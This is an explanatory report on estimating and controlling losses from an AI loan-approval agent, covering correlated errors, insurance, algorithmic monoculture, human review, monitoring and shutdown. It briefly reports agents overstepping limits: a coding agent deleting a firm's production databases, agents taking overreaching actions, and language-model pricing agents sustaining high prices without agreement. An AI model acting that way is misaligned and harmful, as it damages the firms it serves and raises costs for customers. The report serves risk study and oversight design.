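### What the modellers have not solved

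Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where 22 experts discussed the unsolved problems of AI risk modelling. A lender also faces several of these problems.

Analysts don't agree on which kind of diagram suits which risk, and two teams that choose different ones may be unable to compare their results. Most modellers treat their estimates as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Modelling how the estimates are related takes a lot of work, since five estimates have ten pairs that could be related, and ten estimates have 45. Adding detail may not help, because a more complex model can make a guess look precise when data are sparse. Analysts can also model only some of the possible scenarios, so many estimates are lower bounds. The lender's figure of four wrong payouts is one example, because it leaves out the outdated bank records and any applications that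 the loan officer wrongly approves.

Relying on experts is also difficult because few people understand both AI and the field in which a firm uses it. Murray and colleagues have tried using language models in place of experts. The workshop participants were interested but cautious, because the estimates would come from the same kind of system that the assessor is trying to judge. The lender would have this problem if it asked a language model how often language models make the same mistake.

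The hardest problem for catastrophic risks is that modellers cannot check their estimates against what happens without waiting for a catastrophe. The lender can check its estimate by having staff recheck the income on 3,000 of the month's 6,000 approved loans. They should find about two wrong payouts if the month's true number is 4, and about ten if it is 20. At ten minutes a loan, this would take 500 hours, so planting 1,000 errors in a test system would probably be cheaper. The experts generally favoured updating a model when the evidence changes instead of relying only on a fixed calendar. For the lender, a new version of the language model or a new kind of forgery would be a reason to repeat the calculation.

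Jackson and colleagues also suggest building several models with different assumptions. Even if the totals differ, the same safeguard may help most in each model. The lender can compare three possible improvements this way, using its two extreme assumptions about the existing checks.

| Change | Wrong payouts if the checks are independent | Wrong payouts if they overlap as far as possible |
|---|---|---|
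| None | 4 | 20 |
| Add a language model that reads the same documents and misses 20% | 0.8 | 20 |
| Halve the agent's error rate | 2 | 10 |
| Compare the income with a current record from the bank, missing 20% independently | 0.8 | 4 |

Another language model could prevent most of the wrong payouts or none of them. The bank record does at least as well as every other option under both assumptions, so on these figures the lender could choose it without knowing the beta factor.

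## Putting losses in money, for one firm and across a market

The lender expects between 4 and 20 wrong payouts a month, depending on how much its two checks overlap. To decide whether it can accept this risk, it has to estimate the losses in money. The simplest way is to multiply their frequency by their severity, which is the average cost of one event.

Each wrong payout puts $20,000 at risk, but some borrowers repay part or all of the loan. If the lender loses half the money on average, or $10,000 per wrong payout, its expected monthly loss is $40,000 at 4 wrong payouts and $200,000 at 20. These averages help the lender budget and set interest rates, but a lender with a low average loss can still go bankrupt in a single month.

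### Two patterns with the same average

Suppose the errors are scattered, so that the lender makes about 4 wrong payouts every month and loses about $40,000. Clustered errors might instead mean no wrong payouts in 99 months out of 100 and 400 in the remaining one. The average monthly loss is still $40,000, but the lender loses $4 million in the bad month. A rare loss far larger than the average is called a tail loss.

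To see the difference, the lender needs a loss distribution, which gives the probability of each possible size of loss. Risk managers often describe the far end of it with two figures:

- The 99% value at risk is the smallest amount that covers the loss in at least 99% of months.
- The 99% expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of months.

The table assumes that every wrong payout costs exactly $10,000 and that scattered errors are independent, so their monthly number follows a Poisson distribution.

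| Pattern | Average monthly loss | 99% value at risk | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 scattered errors a month | $40,000 | $90,000 | $102,000 |
| 20 scattered errors a month | $200,000 | $310,000 | $329,000 |
| 400 errors in one month out of 100 | $40,000 | $0 | $4 million |

The value at risk for the system with clustered errors is zero because the lender loses nothing in 99% of months. A manager who compared only value at risk would choose this system, even though it is the only one that can lose the lender $4 million in a month.

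Value at risk can also mislead when a manager adds it up across agents. Suppose the lender used another agent for equipment loans that also lost $4 million in one month out of a hundred, and the two agents' bad months were independent. Each agent would have a value at risk of zero. But the chance that at least one of them has a bad month is 1.99%, so their combined value at risk is $4 million. In 2016, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, chose expected shortfall over value at risk for trading losses, partly because value at risk does not measure how bad the worst cases are.

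Expected shortfall depends on the rarest events, which the lender knows least about. If one month in a hundred is bad, a lender with two years of records has a 79% chance of never having seen a bad month. A lender that has seen none would estimate from its records that its expected loss, value at risk and expected shortfall are all zero.

### Why errors arrive together

Loan officers' mistakes vary from day to day, but an agent reads every application the same way. Suppose the supplier updates the language model, and the agent begins to overstate the income of one in ten of the 4,000 businesses it should refuse each month. If the second language model is also based on the updated model and the consistency check finds no mismatch, the lender makes 400 wrong payouts in a month.

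The 400 payouts come to about 13 a day, too few to push lending over the $5 million daily limit. The lender records its first missed payments four months after lending, so without another warning it could make 1,600 wrong payouts and lose $16 million.

The lender can estimate how often this might happen even if it never has. If the supplier updates the model every two months, and one update in 50 has a fault this serious, the lender should expect one such fault every hundred months. The one-in-50 figure is mostly a guess, and one in 200 might be just as plausible. The size of the loss is easier to estimate, because it depends on how many bad loans the lender makes each day and how long it takes to notice them. Each day the fault goes unnoticed costs the lender about $133,000.

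### Risk appetite

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of loss a firm's board is willing to accept in pursuit of its goals. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across the G20 countries, published recommended practices for AI in October 2026. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), these practices make the board and senior management responsible for keeping AI adoption in line with the institution's risk appetite.

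The lender's board had considered a limit of $100,000 a month in wrongly paid loans, or five payouts and $50,000 in losses. A limit on the average is not enough, because clustered errors would still meet it. The board could also limit the expected shortfall to $1 million, based on the losses the lender's capital can absorb.

| Pattern | Average below $50,000 | Expected shortfall below $1 million |
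|---|---|---|
| 4 scattered errors a month | Yes | Yes |
| 20 scattered errors a month | No | Yes |
| 400 errors in one month out of 100 | Yes | No |

The remedy depends on which limit the system exceeds. Better checks would reduce the number of scattered errors below 20. For clustered errors, the lender could give each new version of the model only a tenth of the applications until staff had rechecked a sample of its approvals. A bad month would then cost about $400,000.

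### Comparing the agent with people

A risk that looks too high on its own may still be lower than the risk of the alternative. If the lender dropped the agent, loan officers would have to read the applications. At ten minutes each, 10,000 applications would take 1,667 hours, or a month's work for about eleven officers.

| | Agent with clustered errors | Eleven loan officers |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong payouts a month | 4 | 12 |
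| Average loss a month | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| Running costs or wages a month | $20,000 | $77,000 |
| Cost if one reader overstates one in ten incomes that should lead to refusal | $4 million | $360,000 |

On these invented figures, the agent would save the lender $13.7 million over a hundred months, even after the bad month. But the lender has to survive the bad month to collect the savings. An officer who makes the same mistake as the agent affects only her own share of the applications, so the loss is about a tenth as large.

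The officers' 12 errors would be hard to measure in practice. Many firms have never rechecked a large sample of human decisions, so they compare the agent's measured error rate with a guess at the human one. The fairest comparison is to give the agent and the officers the same applications and count wrong refusals as well as wrong payouts.

People's errors can also be correlated. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent. Eleven officers who trained together might all distrust the same kind of business.

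A long record of human errors is a poor guide to an agent's errors. PYMNTS reports that the FSB has withdrawn its July 2026 guidance telling firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents do not reason like humans. The FSB also asks firms to consider the risks of not adopting AI, such as being less able to detect cyber threats.

### Losses missing from the accounts

The lender's accounts leave out the losses of the sound businesses it turns away, and these can be larger than its own. Suppose the agent understates the income of 60 sound businesses a month and refuses them. If the lender would have made $1,000 on each loan, it gives up $60,000 in profit, but it records no loss because it never made the loans. If each business loses $5,000 because it cannot buy stock for the season, their losses come to $300,000, over seven times the lender's $40,000 loss from wrong payouts.

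A stricter rule might cut wrong payouts from 4 to 2 while refusing another 60 sound businesses. The lender's accounts would show $20,000 less in bad loans, but not the $300,000 that the rule had cost other people. The lender should therefore report customers' losses beside its own and set a separate limit for them.

An average of $5,000 also hides differences between businesses. One florist refused a loan may borrow from a relative the next day, while another closes. People without formal records may be refused repeatedly. In *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, a former developer of risk models pointed out that a first-time applicant with no credit history is not necessarily a bad borrower. He added that having no formal credit is considered good in Kenyan culture. The interviews help explain how a score can misjudge such people, but they don't measure how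 many sound borrowers lenders refuse.

### What insurers cover

A lender can insure against some of its own losses. Until recently, many general policies covered AI losses because they did not exclude them. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US market, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* explains that the broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from anyone's use of AI.

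These general liability exclusions would make little difference to a lender that wrongly pays out a loan, because such policies cover harm to others rather than the lender's own bad loans. But National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that similar exclusions will spread to errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services, and to policies that protect directors.

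Cyber insurers have moved in the opposite direction. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion article, reports that leading cyber insurers now state explicitly that they cover security failures caused by AI. But a firm with a $5 million policy might be able to claim only $500,000 for an AI loss, an eighth of what the lender would lose in its bad month.

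Insurers also usually write cyber policies on the assumption that someone broke in. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company. It had valid credentials, so there was no intruder and perhaps no insured event. The lender's agent would also have valid credentials when it sent a wrong payout. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording for such cases. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell specialist cover for problems such as hallucinations and models that perform worse than expected.

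Insurers set premiums to cover expected claims, their own expenses and the cost of the capital they must hold against bad years. Reuters notes that they have few past claims to estimate AI losses from. The cost of capital is a separate difficulty because it depends on whether many customers would claim at the same time.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 lenders, each with a 1% chance of losing $4 million in any given month. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about ten claims a month, or $40 million, and will seldom receive more than 18. If all the lenders use the same language model and lose money only when a bad update affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in most months and $4 billion in the month of the update. An executive at the insurance broker Aon, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims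 arising from one AI provider's error. Some insurers already exclude events that affect many customers at once, so a lender may have no cover when a shared model fails.

### One model, many lenders

When several lenders use the same model, an applicant may get the same wrong answer from all of them. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses one in ten creditworthy florists. If their errors are independent, all five would refuse only one in 100,000, but if they share a model and make the same errors, all five would refuse one in ten.

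*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can also make decisions worse overall, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own. Several independent judgments contain more information than one judgment that every firm copies. Each firm may still prefer the shared algorithm, because the firm bears only part of the resulting loss.

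The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used algorithms from one company, pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played online games. The company reused an applicant's results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer.

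Among people who applied for four positions, pymetrics recommended rejecting 10% from all four. If its decisions had been independent, its average rejection rate of 41.8% would have produced roughly 3%. Among those who applied for ten positions, it recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, again more than chance would predict. Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 models, and none of the 939 people with usable results failed every model. However, applicants needed about 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

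Part of this pattern could reflect real differences between applicants. Even independent recruiters would tend to reject the same weak candidates, and the researchers did not test whether the scores predicted job performance. They compared their results with an experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 US companies, and in that experiment rejections looked independent. But its designers made the applications about equally appealing, so recruiters had less reason to agree on which ones to reject.

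Hedden and Raghavan doubt that sharing a model excludes more people. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people remain without a job however the firms rank the candidates. A shared model may change who those ten are, but not the number. They accept that the argument fails if each firm hires everyone above a fixed score, because separate models would then create more jobs.

Lending is closer to this exception than hiring, because the invented lender approves any business that meets its threshold and has no fixed number of loans to give. But independent lenders also give unsound applicants more chances. If each of five lenders wrongly approves 5% of unsound applicants, 23% can get a loan somewhere, compared with 5% if the lenders share a model.

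Hedden and Raghavan are more convinced by the objection that shared models may stop firms from learning. In their simulations, people who always chose what looked best identified the better of two options less often when they all shared the same information. If every lender refuses florists, none collects the repayment records that would show the model to be wrong.

Buying different models, even from one supplier, may reduce the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that screened job applicants with language models. Applicants were rejected by every firm somewhat more often when the firms used different models from the same company than when they chose models at random, and much more often when they all used the same model. The simulation did not account for whether the rejected applicants suited the jobs.

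### Trading systems that sell together

A trading firm usually estimates its loss by assuming it can sell near the current price. Suppose it holds $10 million of a company's shares and plans to sell if the price falls 5%, for a loss of $500,000. If fifty other firms have systems that react the same way, there may be few buyers at that price. The shares could fall 20% before the firm sells, and it would lose $2 million. Each sale also lowers the price, which may trigger sales by the remaining systems.

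Language models may react alike because they share training data and methods. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the correlation between agents' errors when they forecast the answers to 50 yes-or-no questions. It was about 0.68 for agents on the same model and 0.40 for agents on different models.

If ρ is this correlation, *N* agents have the forecasting power of this many independent ones:

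*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

Ten agents on one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten on different models to about 2.2. However many agents there are, this number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.5 for a single model and 2.5 for different ones, so even a market with a thousand such agents might have very few independent opinions.

The agents were forecasting in a simulated prediction market, so their shared errors do not show that they would sell shares at the same moment. Wang and Saxena's trading tests, in which three recent models all sold everything after the same fake headline, are more direct evidence of that danger, but they were also simulated. Real trading firms differ in their data, their limits and how long they hold shares, and some would buy when others sell. Selling together is also not always a mistake, because a rapid fall after a true headline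 may bring the price to its proper level.

### Prices above the competitive level

Competing pricing systems can arrive at high prices without any agreement between their owners. Suppose two shops each make $100,000 a month when both charge high prices and $60,000 when they compete. A shop that undercuts the other makes $150,000 until its rival notices and cuts prices too. If δ is the value of next month's profit relative to this month's, and competition lasts for good once it starts, undercutting doesn't pay when:

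δ ≥ (150 − 100) / (150 − 60), or about 0.56

If the rival takes two months to notice, the threshold rises to about 0.75. Patience and quick information about rivals therefore make high prices easier to sustain. Most firms value next month's profit at far more than 75% of this month's, so the theory allows high prices in many markets. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory does not predict whether a particular program will reach those prices.

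Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that programs using Q-learning, which learns by trial and error, could reach such prices in simulated markets. But these programs often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that Fish and colleagues therefore tested whether language models, which avoid these obstacles, would also reach such prices. The models did, and changing the prompt affected how high the prices went but did not remove the effect.

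Both groups mostly paired similar agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the sellers differ, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to maximise it over a short one.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
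| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more data on rivals' prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers lowered prices, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. The 36% for three sellers is also a reason not to assume that one more competitor always helps.

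Bichler and colleagues found that the way a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as the model. In their harder test, two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer. Most conventional learning programs ended up pricing near cost. When language models with the same set-up faced each other, those that chose one price each round and saw an unsummarised record of recent rounds and rivals' prices kept prices high. Those that worked from a summary and updated a range of possible prices only every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive level. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the experiment does not show that hiding rivals' prices would be enough to bring prices down. A reviewer who checked only the model and its prompt could easily miss a set-up that keeps prices high.

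Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues in which algorithmic pricing raised profit margins only when all local competitors had adopted it. The best-known legal case concerns shared data rather than programs that learn from each other. The US Department of Justice alleges that landlords gave confidential information to RealPage, whose software recommended rents to them and their competitors. Mondaq's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* describes a proposed judgment that would stop one large apartment manager from using competitors' confidential data in this way.

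*Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* (Monterose, 2026) reports that a judge in Tennessee approved about $360 million in settlements between landlords and renters in October 2026. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that the 41 companies deny wrongdoing and that the case against RealPage continues. The settlements show what such a dispute can cost, but they don't measure how much the software raised rents.

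Overcharging is especially easy to miss in a firm's own assessment, because the firm's accounts record the customers' loss as profit. A lender that uses an agent to set interest rates should compare its rates with its costs, and investigate if its margins grow after competitors adopt similar agents.

### Deposits that leave together

Customers may also let agents manage their savings. Such an agent could compare interest rates, read the news and move money within seconds. Banks lend out most of their deposits for long periods, so they depend on customers not withdrawing their money all at once.

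Suppose a bank has $10 billion in deposits and $1.5 billion in cash, and agents control a fifth of the deposits. If they all withdraw the money in response to the same rumour, the bank has to pay out $2 billion. It would need to borrow or sell assets quickly, perhaps at a loss, which could make the rumour come true. Even without a panic, the bank would spend another $40 million a year if it had to pay an extra 2% interest to stop agents from moving those deposits elsewhere.

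Silicon Valley Bank in California collapsed after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, on 9 March 2023. People made those decisions, so the case shows how fast a modern bank run can be, but not how AI agents would behave. Most of the bank's deposits were above the US insurance limit of $250,000. An agent that checked the limit might leave an insured balance where it was, and could calm a nervous customer. The danger is greater for business accounts with large uninsured balances, especially if many of their agents use the same model and news sources.

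### Warnings about financial stability

International bodies have recently focused on cyberattacks and shared technology. In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (August 2026), Andrew Bailey warned of a possible disorderly fall in markets and of risks from the most advanced AI. Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, highlights the letter's concern about cyberattacks. The FSB's October report added that highly autonomous agents may act outside their intended limits and disrupt the systems they connect to.

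The International Monetary Fund warned against "complacency" in financial markets in the same month. It said a major cyberattack on a critical service or institution could undermine confidence, Khaleej Times reports. Central banks are asking how banks would recover from such an attack. The European Central Bank gave lenders until the end of October to produce plans against AI-enabled attacks. One person familiar with supervisors' thinking said supervisors were also asking euro zone banks to map how they and their suppliers use AI. UK supervisors have encouraged the largest banks to consider recovery systems entirely separate from their main technology, although these are expensive.

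These warnings suggest a scenario for the lender to add, although they do not give it a probability to put into its loss distribution. If its model supplier were unavailable for three days, the lender would delay about 600 loans worth $12 million. Its own loss might be small if the borrowers waited. But if other lenders depended on the same supplier, the businesses would have nowhere else to borrow, and some might be unable to pay their staff that week.

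## Human review, monitoring and shutdown

Once the agent is paying out loans, the lender relies on people and programs to catch the agent's mistakes. These safeguards also fail sometimes, so the lender needs to know how often each one fails, just as it does for the agent.

An automated check reduces errors only if reviewers correct the ones it flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates errors in US food assistance payments. In its main version, AI flags 80% of detectable errors and reviewers correct 80% of the flagged errors, so they fix 64% of detectable errors. With either rate lowered to 60% and the other kept at 80%, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if reviewers saw only flagged cases. Both rates are assumptions, but a lender could measure its own.

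In the earlier event tree, the loan officer could let through more bad loans than the two automatic checks missed, so the lender should measure her error rate before paying for a better check.

### Approving actions or supervising them

A person can approve each action before the agent carries it out, or supervise the agent as it works and step in when something looks wrong. National Law Review explains that the OCC calls these arrangements "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop".

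If loan officers spent five minutes on each of the 6,000 monthly approvals, they would need 500 hours. That is a month's work for more than three officers and would cost about $23,000 at the wages in the earlier comparison. A wrong payout costs $10,000 on average, so the officers would have to stop at least 2.3 a month to cover their wages. They would need to catch 12% of the wrong payouts if 20 a month get past the automatic checks, but 58% if only 4 do. With only 4, an officer would see one wrong approval in every 125 hours of review.

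Officers can also refuse loans they should have approved. If they did this to 1% of the approvals, about 60 sound businesses a month would go without a loan, costing them $300,000 on the earlier estimate.

Reviewing a selection of approvals takes less time than reviewing them all. Officers could check the 1,200 that look riskiest in 100 hours, and those might include half of the wrong payouts. But a good forgery may make an application look safe, so the lender should also review a random sample of the rest.

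One officer could supervise all 200 daily payments from a screen, but she can prevent a loss only by stopping a payment while the money can still be recovered. Greenberg Traurig notes that, in the OCC's framework, oversight may be less effective when reviewers have many approvals to handle or too little time to intervene.

### Experiments on reviewers

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) ran the largest experiment on lending and hiring, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken part in a paid task. Professionals making hiring decisions earned more if the applicant they chose had added up more numbers, and those making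 lending decisions earned more if theirs had returned more of a small sum of money.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

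The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Those who decided alone favoured women, but those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, yet even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. They did not trust the AI enough to benefit from its accuracy, but they still followed it often enough for its discrimination to affect their decisions.

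The stakes in the game were a few euros, and the professionals choosing between two strangers had less information than a loan officer with a full file. But more information does not guarantee good review. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026), three people with lending experience each examined a package of forged documents. They raised a well-founded concern about only 10.6% of the files. If the invented lender's officers did no better, reviewing every approval would not pay for itself even at 20 wrong payouts a month.

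That figure comes from only three people. The forgers changed identity details rather than amounts, and altered amounts can leave sums that don't add up. All the files were forged, so the study can't show how often reviewers would suspect a genuine one.

Approving an agent's actions one at a time has similar weaknesses. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who did this accepted 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40%). Letting people write permission rules in advance made protection worse. In the initial sample, their rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval, although only 16 people wrote rules.

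*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents that handle computer files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring human review can leave people less protected than having no such rule. He examined 41 policies and policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, others call for human discretion, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight.

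His first point is that most research suggests people cannot do what these policies ask of them, because they accept bad advice and reject good advice. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant, which led to more detention. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong advice more, and training did not remove the tendency to defer to machines.

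Second, the promise of review makes officials comfortable with an algorithm they would otherwise reject. When the algorithm causes harm, the blame falls on the person who approved the decision, although managers chose it. Green concludes that if an agency expects its staff to override an algorithm often, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. He would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed review works, and to obtain public approval before using it.

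Green's evidence is mixed in places. He cites a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, cites an experiment in which an algorithm's advice made people's predictions more accurate, but still significantly worse than the algorithm's own. It also cites a 2025 study in which some judges did better than an algorithm.

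The argument is strongest where reviewers predict the same uncertain outcome as the algorithm from much the same information, as when a loan officer disagrees with a 6% probability of default. But an officer who checks an applicant's income against a bank record is verifying a fact, with information the agent may have lacked. Green's demand for evidence still applies to her, and the lender can meet it by planting errors in the files she reviews to see whether she catches them.

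### When review helps

Two studies outside lending suggest that reviewers do better when software helps them examine the evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cited the documents behind its answers. It helped people review requests for default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant does not respond. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and reviewers spent over 25% less time on each requirement.

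*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) deliberately gave people wrong AI advice about which law an online post might break. People who were shown evidence for and against the options, an approach called "evaluative" assistance, were right 28 percentage points more often than those given a conventional explanation of the AI's answer. People also noticed the error much more easily when the suggested law was irrelevant than when it nearly fitted. Loan officers may likewise notice an absurd income figure but miss an incorrect one that looks plausible.

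Better AI can make reviewers less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when the AI was good, because they were "falling asleep at the wheel".

The lender could therefore show the officer the bank record and ask her to write down the income before she sees the agent's decision. A prompt should show her that the payment would send $20,000 to an account opened last week, not just that the agent is requesting approval to "execute payment". The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed also wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

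### What to monitor

The lender needs to monitor the applications the agent receives and the decisions it makes, because checking only whether the agent is running will miss most of its mistakes.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in the applications | Same day | A new kind of applicant; a changed data feed | Mistakes on ordinary applications |
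| Approval rates by trade | Days to months | A version that refuses florists | Wrong approvals and refusals that cancel out |
| Overrides by the loan officer | Same day | Cases where she and the agent disagree | Errors that she also misses |
| Complaints | Days to weeks | Wrongful refusals; missing payments | Loans to people who are happy to have the money |
| Early defaults | Four months | Bad approvals, whatever the cause | Wrongful refusals |

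Defaults are the best evidence of bad lending, but they come too late to serve as an alarm. The lender records the first missed payment four months after making a loan, and by then it has made another 24,000 loans, worth $480 million. Asking for a small repayment after two weeks would give an earlier warning, although a forger could make that payment and default later.

Monitoring the approval rate can reveal a faulty update sooner. The update described earlier, which adds 400 wrong payouts a month, would raise the agent's approval rate from 60% to 64%. With 333 applications a day, the daily rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, so the rise is easy to miss on a single day. Over a week, the standard deviation falls to one point and the rise stands out, provided that the mix of applicants has not changed. The lender would lose about $930,000 in that week,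 compared with $16 million if it waited four months. But the approval rate would not reveal four scattered errors a month, so staff still have to recheck a sample of loans.

A low override rate could mean that the agent is good or that the officer has stopped reading. The lender can tell which by planting errors and counting how many she catches. If she catches 15 of 20, her catch rate is probably between 51% and 91%, so the lender should repeat the test every month and combine the results to narrow that range.

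### Setting limits from the time to stop a fault

The money that leaves during a fault depends on how fast the agent pays and how long the lender takes to react:

money paid out = payments per hour × (hours to notice + hours to stop)

If a fault approves every application, the agent pays out about $0.28 million an hour.

| When the fault starts | Hours to notice and stop it | Money paid out |
|---|---|---|
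| During working hours | 3 | $0.8 million |
| In the evening | 15 | $4.2 million |
| Friday at 6 p.m. | 60 | $16.7 million |

About 40% of this money goes to businesses that the lender should have refused. The $5 million daily limit resets at midnight, so over the weekend it reduces the total only from $16.7 million to $13.3 million.

The lender could instead decide how much it can afford to pay out during a fault and set a limit on loans from that. To keep the total to $1 million over an unattended weekend, it would have to stop at 50 loans, but about 500 businesses normally receive one in that time.

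Noticing a fault sooner burdens applicants less. The payment connection could stop automatically if the agent has approved at least 45 of the last 50 applications. If the normal approval rate is 60% and applications are independent, a given run of 50 has about a three in a million chance of triggering the stop by accident. A fault that approved everything would trigger it after about 38 applications, in under three hours, by which time $760,000 would have been paid out. The rule would not catch the smaller rise to 64%, so the lender also needs the weekly comparison.

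### Caps, stages, delays and shutdown

These controls limit different things, and each has a cost.

| Control | What it limits | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Money paid in a period | Delays sound loans on busy days | Small losses stay below it |
| Staged release | Loans exposed to a new version | Slower improvements | Nobody checks the results between stages |
| Reversible payment | Money lost after a mistake | Borrowers wait | Nobody looks before the delay ends |
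| Shutdown | How long a fault continues | Applicants get no decision | Staff hesitate, or stop the wrong part |

If a staged release sent a tenth of the applications to a new version and it approved them all, it would pay out $1.7 million over the weekend instead of $16.7 million. A firm can also give a system more powers in stages. In June 2024 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, described AI moving from supplying information to assisting people and then to acting for them. He wanted banks to have controls and clear accountability before each move, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024).

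The lender can make payments reversible by holding them before sending them. A 24-hour hold would keep about $4 million recoverable on a normal day, but a hold that began on Friday evening would end long before staff returned. Holding weekend payments until Monday morning would solve this, but some businesses would have to wait more than two days.

Shutdown can also do harm, because each day without the agent delays about 200 loans. If one business in ten loses $1,000 because its money arrives late, a day's shutdown would cost $20,000. The fault that adds 400 wrong payouts a month costs $133,000 a day, so stopping the agent is worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 15%. For a fault that approves everything and costs $1.3 million a day, the threshold is 1.5%. Staff should know such thresholds in advance, because waiting until they are certain could be the most expensive choice.

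The lender also needs another way to process urgent cases, because one officer can read only about 48 applications in an eight-hour day, a seventh of the usual number. National Law Review (2026) suggests rehearsing how to suspend an agent, revoke its access, preserve its logs and reverse its actions. Before restarting the agent, the lender must check which payments have already gone out, or the agent may send them again.

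### Knight Capital

Knight Capital had a staged release, position limits and people watching its trades, but it still lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of a fault in software that didn't use AI. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings.

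Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Power Peg, an old function in SMARS, used a counter to stop once it had filled the original order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

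In 2012 Knight Capital wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg, an old trading function. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

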